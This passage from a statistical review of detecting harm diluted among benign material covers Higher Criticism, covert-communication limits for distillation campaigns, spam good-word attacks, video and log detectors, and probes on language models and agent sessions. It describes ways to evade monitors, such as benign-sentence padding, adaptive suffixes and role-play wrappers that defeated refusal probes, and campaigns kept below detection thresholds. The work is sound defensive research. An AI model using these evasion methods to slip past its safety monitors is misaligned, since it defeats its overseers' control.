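4. Take the largest HCᵢ and flag the set if it exceeds a critical value, which the host can find by simulating clean sets.

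Step 3 compares the number of items that are at least as extreme as the i-th with the number a clean set would have, in standard deviations. For ten harmful items with a shift of 4 among 10,000, the average counts at four cutoffs are:

| p-value cutoff | Clean set | Contaminated set | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 509 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 109 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 18 | 2.6 |
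| 0.01% | 1 | 7 | 6.1 |

A test at Tukey's 5% level would miss this set, but a test at the 0.01% cutoff detects it. If the harmful items were fainter and more numerous, the largest excess would be at a looser cutoff, and the same calculation would find it. Higher Criticism therefore reaches the detection boundary in both regimes without requiring knowledge of the harmful share or the shift.

Searching for the largest HCᵢ across more items raises the critical value only slightly if p-values below 1/n are ignored. In Donoho and Jin's simulations of this trimmed version, the critical value for a 5% false-positive rate per set rose from 3.17 at 1,000 items to 3.30 at 125,000. The original version has a critical value of about 4.75, because a single very small p-value can produce a huge HCᵢ. The smallest p-value alone pushes it over that limit in about 4% of clean sets, so a slightly stricter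 maximum test would raise most of the same false alarms. By the same reasoning, the original version detects at least 61% of the contaminated million-item sets in the example, compared with 64% for the maximum test, while the trimmed version would usually miss them.

Higher Criticism is more useful when the harm is spread across more items, each less blatant. Donoho and Jin simulated sets of 1,000,000 items in which 1,000 were harmful, with a shift of 2, and the Higher Criticism values of clean and contaminated sets were well separated over 100 runs. At a 5% false-positive rate per set, the mean would detect 64% of the contaminated sets and the maximum 39%. For an upload with five blatant violations, the simpler maximum works almost as well as Higher Criticism.

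### Finding the harmful items

A test can show that a set contains harmful items without identifying them. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) gives the signal strength, r, needed to identify them. Finding most of the harmful items with few false flags requires r to exceed β. Finding all of them with no false flags requires r to exceed (1 + √(1−β))², because the lowest harmful score must exceed the highest benign score.

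For ten harmful items, these conditions give the following minimum shifts:

| Task | 10,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the set contains harm | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Find most harmful items, few false flags | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Find every harmful item, no false flags | 6.4 | 7.4 |

A host could reduce the noise by averaging several independent scores for each image. Gao and Stoev calculate that, at β = 3/4, a signal just strong enough for detection needs three times as many observations for approximate recovery and nine times as many for exact recovery. Nine classifiers with independent errors are hard to find, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

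The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure achieves approximate recovery when the condition for it is met. It finds the largest k for which the kth-smallest p-value, p₍ₖ₎, is at most qk/n, and flags the k items with the smallest p-values. This keeps the expected proportion of false flags at or below q. When signals are faint, the procedure flags very few items. Donoho and Jin recommend Higher Criticism for that case because it tests only whether any signal exists.

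These standards are stricter than a host with human reviewers needs. Once the alarm has gone off, a short ranked list of items to check may be enough. In the million-item example, a shift of 4 is too small for even approximate recovery, but the 50 highest-scoring items would include about five of the ten harmful ones on average. A reviewer could check all 50 in a few minutes.

### Heavy tails

Real benign scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and the top of the distribution matters most. Under a bell curve, a benign score of 6 is almost impossible. A moderation classifier may give medical photographs or news reports about violence scores that extreme far more often than the curve implies.

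An example from Donoho and Jin shows how much the assumed distribution matters. They computed a Higher Criticism value of 6.1 for the activity of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients. In simulations based on the bell curve, the probability of such a value without any signal was about 0.00005. When they shuffled the actual data to remove any signal, the probability was about 0.01, or 200 times as high. The result was still significant, but a host with thousands of uploads a day would get far more false alarms than it planned for if it relied on the bell curve.

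A host can avoid assuming a bell curve by computing p-values from real benign items. Donoho and Jin describe a disease-surveillance system that computes them from past case counts. If d of T past counts were higher than today's, the p-value is (d + 1)/(T + 1), so it can't be smaller than 1/(T + 1). To use the maximum at a 5% false-positive rate per set, a host would therefore need about 200,000 benign reference images for sets of 10,000 and about 20 million for sets of 1,000,000.

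Better p-values correct the false-alarm rate but don't restore the lost power. In *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, Arias-Castro and Ying (2018) studied benign scores with power-law tails, where the chance of exceeding x falls only as x^(−a). For these scores, Higher Criticism and other tests that count scores above a cutoff no longer reach the best achievable boundary. A scan test does better because it looks for any interval of scores that contains too many items, so it can detect harmful items bunched around one value when extreme benign scores are widely scattered.

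Heavy tails also make padding much more effective. When a = 2, doubling a high score makes it a quarter as common among benign items. In that case, by Arias-Castro and Ying's formulas, padding a set that contains ten harmful items from 10,000 to 1,000,000 items multiplies the shift that cutoff tests need by about 10, and the shift that the scan test needs by about 4.6. Under a bell curve, the same padding multiplies the boundary shift by only about 1.5. The slow loss of power in the earlier table is therefore a best case.

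The scan test is hard to recommend as a general replacement. In Arias-Castro and Ying's simulations with 30,000 items, it outperformed the other tests when tails were heaviest, but Higher Criticism and a similar test outperformed it when tails were lighter. It also relies on the harmful items having similar scores, and an attacker could presumably vary those scores.

The theory holds up fairly well between these extremes. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive a boundary for a general class of distributions and prove that Higher Criticism reaches it under mild conditions, which the power-law case presumably violates. Arias-Castro and Ying report that Higher Criticism is also optimal for tails that fall off exponentially, while the maximum is suboptimal at every β. With such tails and ten harmful items among 10,000, Higher Criticism needs a shift of about 4.6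 and the maximum about 6.9, where the tail shrinks by a factor of e over each unit.

### Correlated items

Near-duplicates cause more false alarms in Higher Criticism and have the opposite effect on the maximum. Suppose a clean set of 10,000 photographs consists of 500 groups of 20 identical pictures. At a p-value cutoff of 1%, about 100 photographs pass on average, but they pass in groups of 20. If seven groups pass instead of the expected five, that makes 140 photographs. Higher Criticism treats this as an excess of four standard deviations, well above the trimmed version's critical value of about 3.2. Seven or more groups pass in almost a quarter of clean sets, and other cutoffs add further false alarms.

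The maximum is less likely to cause a false alarm here, because the set contains only 500 distinct pictures. A threshold chosen to flag 5% of clean sets would flag about 0.3% of such sets. In a related result, Gao and Stoev prove that if the errors have light enough tails, a simple high threshold finds all sufficiently strong signals, however the errors are correlated. This is because the highest error grows fastest when errors are independent. A host that can't model how its users' items resemble each other therefore has a good reason to prefer the maximum.

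Correlation can also help the defender if its pattern is known. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise*, transform the scores before computing the statistic, which outperforms standard Higher Criticism. Their approach suits noise whose correlations fade quickly from one item to the next, as they might in a photo library sorted by time. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, derives critical values for correlated scores, including some that don't follow a bell curve, and says this problem had been largely open. This method also requires dependence to weaken with distance, which doesn't describe thousands of accounts reacting to the same news on the same day well. Higher Criticism did badly when Khilar tried it on chat traffic.

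Statisticians are still working on how to identify individual items when their scores are correlated. According to *Bayesian Model Pursuit and Near-Oracle Sparse Signal Discovery Under Dependence* (2026), methods that treat each p-value separately can become very unstable when dependence is strong. *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality of Sparse Multiple Testing Procedures under One-Factor Dependence* (2026) examines the case where one common factor moves all the scores together, as might happen if a classifier scored every night-time photograph too high.

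### Attackers who choose their items

The model draws benign scores at random, but an attacker can choose padding that scores low. In the example with 10,000 items, if none of the padding exceeds the 0.1% cutoff, the count above that cutoff falls from 18 to 8. A clean set would be expected to have 10, so the excess disappears. At the 0.01% cutoff, the excess only falls from 6.1 to 5.1 standard deviations. Low-scoring padding can therefore hide faint signals from Higher Criticism more easily than strong ones. It doesn't help the attacker any further against a test on the maximum score, which is already unaffected by scores below its threshold.

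The attacker gains far more by disguising the harmful items than by adding padding. If disguise reduces their shift from 4 to 2, the chance that the maximum score flags the set of 10,000 falls from 98.5% to 12%, a larger drop than a hundredfold increase in padding causes. A better aggregation rule couldn't recover much of that loss, because a standard likelihood-ratio bound shows that no rule using only these scores can detect more than about 23% of such sets at a 5% false-positive rate per set.

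## What can be detected when harmful items resemble ordinary ones

The provider has to judge the mixture as a whole when no single item stands out, as in a distillation campaign made up of ordinary questions. A better aggregation rule can't help in that case.

Khilar derives four limits on what a provider can learn this way. The provider sees every query from every account but has no other way to link the accounts. The set is one week of traffic, so the false-positive rate α is the fraction of clean weeks that a test flags. The proofs apply standard arguments, some from the 1940s, to a new problem.

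### The benign-coordination barrier

A monitor can score groups of accounts by how distinctive their queries are and flag any week in which the highest score passes a threshold. Even in a clean week, some benign group has the highest score. To flag only 1% of clean weeks, the provider must set the threshold at the level that the highest benign score exceeds in 1% of weeks. Khilar calls this level the benign-coordination barrier. The monitor catches only campaigns that score above it. The barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen an attack.

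The more benign groups there are, the more distinctive a harmful campaign must be to be detected. Suppose the number of benign groups in a week follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with an average of ν. If each group independently exceeds a threshold τ with probability F(τ), the chance that none does is exp(−νF(τ)). Setting this equal to 1 − α, where α is the weekly chance of at least one false alarm, gives F(τ) ≈ α/ν for small α. At α = 1%, a campaign must be more distinctive than 99% of benign groups if there is an average of one group a week, and more distinctive than 99.99% if there are 100.

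In a simulation with 100 accounts, 20 of them the attacker's, Khilar's tests caught every campaign when benign users acted independently, but none when the benign traffic contained a single tight cluster of ten accounts. Real chat logs fit the formula less well, so it is only a qualitative guide. The threshold for one of the scores stayed roughly the same as the population grew from 250 to 10,000 accounts, although these populations combined accounts from different weeks, which probably removed much of the coordination.

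### Benign groups that behave exactly like a campaign

Some benign groups may send queries with the same joint distribution as a campaign's, matching it in the pattern across accounts as well as in topics. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of clean weeks, independently of the other traffic. A test that flags at most a fraction α of clean weeks can then flag at most α/π of the weeks with a campaign.

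A week with the campaign looks just like a clean week in which the benign group appears, so the test flags both with the same probability, x. If the benign group appears in a fraction π of clean weeks, flagging those weeks adds πx to the false-positive rate. That rate cannot exceed α, so x is at most α/π. If the group appears in one clean week in five and α is 1%, the test catches the campaign in at most 5% of the weeks it runs. Raising α to 10% raises the limit to 50%. If the group appears in 1% of clean weeks or fewer, the formula sets no limit at α = 1%.

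The argument comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) call a method secure if a warden who can freely sample ordinary communication still can't tell whether a message hides another. They prove that such methods exist under a standard cryptographic assumption, but the sender needs a perfect source of ordinary messages. They warn that if a person is the source, the samples may not be independent, and a real warden would exploit this. A distiller has the same problem unless its accounts forward requests from real customers, which is why Khilar considers such relays the hard case.

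### Small differences take time to detect

If a campaign differs even slightly from benign traffic, and keeps doing so, the provider can accumulate evidence over many weeks. *Relative entropy* measures how quickly the evidence builds up. Let P₁(x) be the probability of observing x in a week with the campaign and P₀(x) its probability in a clean week. Then

D(P₁‖P₀) = the average of ln[P₁(x)/P₀(x)] over weeks with the campaign.

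The logarithm is positive when an observation is more likely with a campaign than without one. D is the average evidence per week, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Abraham Wald published the matching test in 1945. The provider adds up the weekly logarithms and raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α). In clean traffic, the chance that the total ever reaches this threshold is at most α. During a campaign, the total grows by D a week on average, so the alarm comes after about ln(1/α)/D weeks. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test can be faster on average if it has the same false-alarm guarantee and is certain to raise an alarm eventually. Their proof assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution.

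Here α is the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter standard than a weekly false-alarm rate. If weeks are independent, a test that flags 1% of clean weeks has about a 41% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of clean weeks, and the provider combines its weekly flags with Wald's test at α = 1%:

| Campaign weeks flagged | Relative entropy per week | Average wait in weeks |
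|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 32 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 112 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1,177 |

Khilar concludes that imitating ordinary users delays detection but doesn't prevent it as long as some difference remains. That is true, but the delay in the bottom row is almost 23 years, so a campaign that collects what it needs in three months escapes detection in practice.

A real provider doesn't know P₁ and has to estimate P₀ from past traffic. Khilar's practical version therefore replaces the likelihood ratio with a measure of how unusual the week is compared with past windows of traffic. With 320 past windows, one week can add at most 2.24 to the running total. The alarm level is ln(100), or 4.61, so even a blatant campaign takes three weeks to catch.

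Watching traffic over several weeks can also separate a campaign from an identical benign group that comes and goes. If the benign group has a one-in-five chance of appearing each week, independently of other weeks, the chance that it appears in all of three given weeks is 0.8%, so a campaign that ran through all three would stand out. But if a company runs the same benchmark every week, its traffic will set off the alarm too.

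### The square-root law

A distiller usually wants some queries more than others. Let p be the share of benign queries that would be useful to it, and c the larger share of useful queries it wants in its own campaign. The hardest campaign to detect consists entirely of ordinary queries but includes useful ones more often than benign traffic does.

To see why, split the relative entropy into two parts. One part depends on how often queries fall in the useful category, and the other on which queries appear inside and outside it. The second part is zero if the campaign has the same mix as benign traffic within each category. The first part remains, and per query it is

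d(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − p)].

When c is close to p, the relative entropy is about (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). The difference is squared because relative entropy is smallest at c = p, where its slope is zero. Halving the difference therefore cuts the evidence per query to about a quarter.

Over n queries, the campaign sends m = n(c − p) more useful queries than the same number of benign queries would contain. The total evidence is about m²/(2p(1 − p)n), which reaches ln(1/α) when

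m = √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)).

In the chat logs that Khilar studied, 1.48% of benign queries were in the useful category, mathematics. A campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks sends 19,680, and the same number of benign queries would include about 291 useful ones. At α = 1%,

m = √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51.

The campaign could therefore send about 342 useful queries, instead of 291, before an ideal test would be expected to raise an alarm. Running four times as long would only double this surplus, to about 103 queries, so the average surplus would drop from 4.3 queries a week to 2.1.

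A surplus of 51 can still be detected, because it is about three times the standard deviation of the benign count, which is about 17. A single test at the end of the twelve weeks, with a 1% false-positive rate, would catch it about 76% of the time. The formula gives the surplus for which the average wait for an alarm is twelve weeks, so some alarms come sooner.

Research on covert communication uses a stricter standard. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, study radio signals hidden in noise and require the observer's false-alarm and miss rates to add up to at least 1 − ε, where pure guessing gives 1. With ε = 0.1, the surplus in the example falls from 51 queries to about 4. The stricter standard changes only the constant, so the surplus still grows as the square root of n.

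The same square-root law holds in very different settings. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* found that the amount of data a sender can safely hide in a batch of images or other files grows only as the square root of their number. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (Sahithi, Yardi and Ravi, 2026) examines a server operator who secretly runs extra jobs alongside a customer's. Over n busy periods, the operator can hide about √n extra jobs, whether the customer sees the number of jobs in each period or only the period's length. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) assumes the warden knows everything it could physically learn about the legitimate signals. This changes the constant but not the square-root scaling.

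### What the bounds assume

The square-root law holds only if the provider knows the benign share p exactly. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that a sender can hide an amount proportional to n when the warden is unsure how strong the noise is. Ahmadi and colleagues explicitly exclude lasting uncertainty of this kind.

The bound from Agrawal and colleagues shows why uncertainty about benign traffic matters. If benign traffic could follow any of several distributions, D becomes the relative entropy to the closest of them. Suppose the provider knows only that the benign share for a group of accounts lies between 1.48% and 1.78%. A campaign that raises the share to 1.78% is consistent with benign traffic, so D is zero and waiting doesn't help the provider detect it. Compared with a share of 1.48%, the surplus is 59 queries over twelve weeks and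 256 over a year, and it grows in proportion to time.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that, in practice, neither the attacker nor the detector knows the source of ordinary material perfectly, so perfect hiding is unlikely for anything as complex as digital media.

The figure of 51 also assumes that the monitor knows which accounts to watch. If half of a campaign's queries are useful, d(c‖p) is 1.42, and an ideal monitor watching the right accounts would need only three or four queries on average. But Khilar's detectors, which had to find the accounts themselves, almost never caught such a campaign at 1,640 queries a week.

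Khilar also considers a monitor that knows what type of user each account resembles but not which accounts belong to the attacker. Suppose about 250 of 100,000 accounts (0.25%) are mainly mathematics users, with a standard deviation of 16. If the attacker's accounts look exactly like these, the monitor can use only the total count. At α = 1%, an ideal test would need twelve weeks on average to detect about 14 extra accounts, and longer to detect fewer. This calculation treats users as independent. If shared deadlines tripled the standard deviation, the number of extra accounts detectable in the same average time would triple to about 42.

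The waiting times also assume that the campaign is already running at a steady level when the provider starts watching. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, explain that a sender can hide more if the warden doesn't know when the transmission happens, because the warden must then search a much longer period. Weeks may also not be independent of each other. If a benign trend lasts two months, a test that treats those eight weeks as independent observations will raise too many false alarms.

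### Evidence from outside the queries

These limits apply to a provider that only reads queries. A provider that sees more can distinguish two groups with identical queries if the accounts in one of them share a payment card, network address or device. To stay hidden, a campaign would have to match benign groups in everything the provider observes. Khilar's analysis assumes that the attacker has already removed such links.

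The provider can also intervene. Hopper and colleagues distinguish passive wardens, who only watch, from active ones, who alter messages. During the Second World War, for example, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a hidden meaning.

Khilar proposes an active test of whether two groups of accounts are related. The provider slows down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether a second group, chosen in advance, takes over its work. If the groups are unrelated, the second group's traffic would have been the same under any schedule. The provider can therefore calculate the result for every schedule it might have drawn and see how extreme the actual result is. Because the provider randomizes the schedule, the false-positive rate is correct however much benign traffic drifts or clusters, as long as an unrelated second group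 doesn't respond to the slowdown.

The simulations had twelve weekly periods and 4,094 possible schedules. In 120 runs in which the attacker did not respond, the test raised one false alarm, at a nominal rate of 1%. When the flagged group held about half of the attacker's accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved that group's work to the other accounts within a week. It missed campaigns that dropped the work, but those campaigns lost 40% of their throughput.

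Legitimate customers also move work between accounts when one slows down. In 82% to 98% of runs, the test flagged a benign team of 20 accounts that moved work this way automatically. The test takes three months, and Khilar estimates that it would slow down 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected.

A gentler intervention also failed to distinguish a campaign from a benign team that shared answers. In another simulation, the provider added one of four equivalent follow-up suggestions, chosen at random, to each answer and checked whether other accounts acted on it. When a campaign based 10% of its later queries on these suggestions, the provider detected it within four weeks 62% of the time, but it flagged the benign team at the same rate.

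## Experiments on long documents, logs and videos

A single long input is easier to experiment on than the traffic of many accounts. A researcher can surround the known harmful part of an email, log or video with benign material and count how often a detector still flags it. Most researchers choose the benign material in advance rather than searching for filler that is especially effective against the detector. A real attacker may be able to study the detector and adapt, so these results are a best case for the defender.

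### Good words in spam

The statistical spam filters of the early 2000s treated an email as a set of words. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, gave each word the weight

ln[P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail)]

and blocked the message if the weights added up to more than a threshold. A word that is equally common in both kinds of mail has a weight of zero, so making a message longer doesn't by itself help the spammer, as it would against a mean. The spammer needs "good words", which are more common in legitimate mail and have negative weights.

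*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many words typical of legitimate email spammers must add to get half of their blocked messages through. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up word weights, but they learn those weights differently. Both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate messages, which Lowd and Meek attributed partly to labelling mistakes.

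Random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Words that are frequent in news, books or conversation worked only in bulk, at roughly 850 to 2,100 words per message. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam did much better, and a spammer who could send test messages through the filter needed fewer still:

| How the spammer finds good words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
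|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public texts | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum-entropy filter was less safe than the other one because it gave some words very large negative weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only nine of them. A test with guessed words alone would have ranked the two filters in the wrong order, since the maximum-entropy filter looks slightly safer in the first row. That filter also missed 31% less spam when there was no attack.

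Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. In their test, an attack that added up to 100 words per message cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on mail that included such spam, the filters blocked about as much as before the attack. However, the added words in the training and test messages came from the same lists, so a spammer with a new list could presumably get through until the next retraining.

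Padded spam can also make a filter mark more legitimate mail as spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which padding raised a filter's false-positive rate in this way. The experimenters proposed ignoring common words, or treating as neutral any word that an attacker could easily guess.

### Judging the parts of an email separately

In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) tried a defence that didn't depend on retraining. They split each email into two or three parts and trained a multiple-instance classifier that combined the parts with noisy-or, a reasonable choice for so few parts.

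They sorted 36,674 emails by date into 11 groups, trained on each group and tested on the next. In the test groups, they added up to 500 good words to half of the spam messages. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam, then measured recall:

| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 words added to half the spam | Padded spam caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
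| Parts sorted by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89% |
| Top and bottom halves | 97.2% | 67.3% | 37% |
| Whole message, logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 15% |
| Whole message, naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 2% |

The last column assumes that each filter still caught unpadded spam at its original rate. On that assumption, the attack was more effective than the overall recall suggests. Naive Bayes, for example, missed nearly all the padded messages even though its overall recall was 50%.

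The most robust method sorted an email's words into three groups by whether they were typical of spam, neutral or typical of legitimate mail in the training data. Good words added to a spam email mostly fell into the legitimate group and left the spam group unchanged. When Jorgensen and colleagues kept only the spam group, padding had no effect, but recall never exceeded 75.7%. Monotone malware detectors also trade recall for resistance to padding.

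Splitting an email in half helps the filter only if the padding stays in one half. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the 500 words through the message instead of appending them, recall fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. They also simulated an attacker who knew the training data and the exact words the filter used. Recall was then 74.3% for the method that sorted words and 5.7% for logistic regression, and precision fell as well. They considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

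A test of a filter based on data compression shows how the position of padding can distort a result. The filter read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, which may have cut off much of the padding at the end. When it read 10,000 bytes, its recall under the same attack fell to 62.7%.

### Surveillance video

A surveillance video may contain a few seconds of crime among several minutes of ordinary activity. Detecting the crime is much the same problem as detecting adversarial dilution, although no attacker has added the benign footage. Marking the exact moments is slow, so researchers usually train detectors on videos labelled only as normal or anomalous.

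For *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) collected 1,900 videos, half of them normal and half showing events such as burglaries, fights and road accidents. This dataset, now called UCF-Crime, is still a standard test. They divided each video into 32 segments and trained a network to score the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video above the highest-scoring segment of a normal one. The highest-scoring normal segment is the one most likely to cause a false alarm, so the training concentrates on the hardest cases.

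The network reached an AUC of 75.4%, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An ordinary classifier trained on the same video labels, with no step for picking out the relevant segment, reached 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. It gave almost all the test videos very low scores.

Sultani and colleagues divided each video into a fixed number of segments and averaged the visual features within each segment before scoring it, so a short event would be easier to miss in a longer video. In an hour-long video, a segment lasts almost two minutes, and averaging would dilute a five-second assault before the method took the maximum score across segments. Segments of fixed length would avoid this, but a long video would then have more segments that could cause a false alarm.

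Training on one segment per video also wastes information and can go wrong if the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video is normal. In *Weakly-supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Robust Temporal Feature Magnitude Learning*, Tian, Pang and colleagues (2021) therefore trained on the top k segments of each video. They ranked segments by the magnitude of their feature vectors, which the network learned to make large for anomalous segments and small for normal ones. Their method outperformed earlier ones on four benchmarks.

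Tian and colleagues also proved that the expected gap between anomalous and normal videos doesn't shrink as k increases up to the number of anomalous segments, and that it vanishes as k becomes very large. The second result matches the photo example, in which a large k brought back the dilution. The first result follows largely from their assumption that, in that range, a selected segment is anomalous with probability k/(k + ε), for a small positive ε. This probability rises with k by definition, so the proof doesn't show that a larger k would help when the ranking is poor.

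Results on UCF-Crime have continued to improve. *Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 89.4% from two separately trained networks, compared with 86.2% when the components were trained together. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 87.2% with an older, widely used set of visual features, and a false-alarm rate of 0.54%. If that rate is the share of normal frames flagged, a camera running for 24 hours would produce nearly eight minutes of falsely flagged footage.

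When anomalies are rare, a detector can have a high AUC but poor precision. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), a detector called FEAWAD had an AUC of about 0.80 on UCF-Crime, but its precision averaged about 0.21 across recall levels, meaning that roughly four-fifths of what it flagged was normal.

A detector can also have a high AUC without finding the event. AUC is usually calculated by comparing frames from different videos, so a model could score well by learning which kinds of places appear in crime footage. *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) therefore also calculates AUC within individual videos, where the model has to distinguish the event from the ordinary footage around it.

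### Computer logs

*NLLog* describes a system that judges each session by a weighted average of its log lines, and tests it by inserting benign lines into anomalous sessions from two public datasets. At 50% padding, recall fell from 100% to 93.5% on HDFS, a set of logs from a distributed file system. On BGL, a set of logs from a supercomputer, recall fell from about 96% but stayed above 92%.

This attack is mild because it cuts the harmful share by at most half, whether 50% refers to the original session or the padded one. In the photo example, 9,000 extra images cut the share to a tenth. The paper calls the design "inherently vulnerable" to flooding because it relies on an average. It also notes that the false-positive rate barely changed, but this is little evidence of robustness because the benign sessions received no padding.

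When NLLog flags a session, it shows an analyst up to 15 lines, ranked by how much they contributed to the decision. For BGL, the researchers checked where the first line labelled as anomalous appeared in this ranking:

| Padding | Sessions with a labelled line in the top 5 | In the top 15 | Median rank of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 8 |
| 25% | 10% | 90% | 8 |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 9 |

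An analyst who saw only five lines would have missed the labelled ones in nearly every session, even without padding. The paper attributes this to anomalies in these logs appearing as clusters of related lines, with no single line that reveals them. All the percentages are multiples of ten, so the check may have covered as few as ten sessions. The ranking depends on how each line affects the session's average, so a detector that scored lines individually might order them differently.

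### Padding prompts to a language model

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, ran a more demanding test on a language-model probe. The probe gives each token a harm score, and the detector averages these scores over the prompt. If the average exceeds zero, the system steers the model towards refusing.

The attack appended benign sentences to harmful prompts. With two added sentences, the detector still worked and only 2.5% of attacks succeeded. With eight, it flagged 6% of the prompts and 90% of attacks succeeded. The average harm score had fallen from 7.86 to −3.8.

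But benign prompts averaged −23.69, so the padded prompts were still easy to tell apart from them, and only the threshold was wrong. When Bosco and Srinivasan moved the threshold to about −18, which flagged 1% of benign prompts, the detector caught every harmful prompt they tried with up to 256 added sentences.

This worked because the filler scored well above −18. The average of a heavily padded prompt approaches the average of its padding, and here it levelled off near zero. The filler may have scored so much higher than ordinary benign prompts because the model processed it after a harmful request. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that filler written to look strongly anti-harmful could push the average below the threshold. Filler that scored only as low as a typical benign prompt would also do this once it made up more than about 82% of the tokens.

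The stronger remedy is a harm-weighted average, in which a token's weight grows exponentially with its harm score, so low-scoring filler gets almost no weight. The score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, far above the threshold of 6.

A rule this close to the maximum is also likely to raise false alarms on long benign inputs, as the maximum does. The dilution test gives detection rates for increasingly long harmful prompts, but no separate false-positive rate for benign prompts of the same length. The 1% false-positive rate may therefore not hold for a user who submits a long report.

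Bosco and Srinivasan also tested an adaptive attacker, using a search program to find text that would lower the plain average when added to the end of a harmful prompt. Against the original threshold of zero, this text reduced detection from 100% to 0% and raised the attack's success rate from 6.7% to 95%. The recalibrated average and the harm-weighted average still caught every prompt. A second search targeted the harm-weighted average directly and also failed after 200 rounds.

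The second search failed because these models process text from left to right, so text at the end can't change the scores of the tokens before it, although text placed before or around a request can. On another model, RWKV-6, wrapping harmful prompts in role-play instructions reduced the probe's detection rate from 100% to 0%. The wrapper changed how the model represented the request, so the harmful tokens no longer stood out. A better average can't correct that, just as it couldn't help when disguised images scored 0.02. Bosco and Srinivasan didn't test an attacker who rewrites the harmful request itself.

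### A probe for long hacking sessions

The probe from Alfano and colleagues monitors much longer inputs. Their test set contains 6,282 recorded sessions with AI agents, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000. The probe scores every token, using information retained from earlier in the session. A chunk's score is its highest token score, and the probe flags the session if any chunk scores above the threshold.

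Because this is the maximum rule, the researchers calibrated it on whole benign sessions to control false alarms. With at most 5% of those sessions flagged, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The probe's false-positive rate on new benign sessions was 5.44%.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same process as the test data. Kimi K3 received only a written policy and judged each chunk once. On short, isolated requests from another benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models outperformed the probe when the false-positive rate had to stay below 10%.

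False alarms also depended on the type of benign traffic. The 5% threshold was set on deliberately difficult benign sessions, many of them about security. Among 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, the same threshold flagged 0.56%. A probe that used attention pooling flagged 1.62%. A provider that calibrated on ordinary coding alone would presumably choose a lower threshold and so flag many more legitimate security researchers.

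Alfano and colleagues also compared training the probe on chunk labels with training it on one label per session. Chunk labels made it better at locating harm, and session labels made it better at deciding whether a session contained any. A provider that wants to interrupt a harmful action needs to locate it, but one that only selects sessions for human review may prefer a probe that is better at classifying whole sessions.

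Both the probe and the language models became less accurate at detection as the preceding text grew. The added length may not be the cause, because later parts of a session also differ in content. Only 29 of the sessions in this comparison had chunks preceded by at least 128,000 tokens.

Finally, the researchers replayed attacks that had already succeeded against the underlying model. The attacks came from Shade, an automated system that adjusts its approach based on the model's responses. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the model's response was counted as blocked. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. Shade had never received the probe's alerts, so it couldn't adapt to them the way Lowd and Meek's spammer adapted to the filter.

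## Experiments on query traffic and groups of accounts

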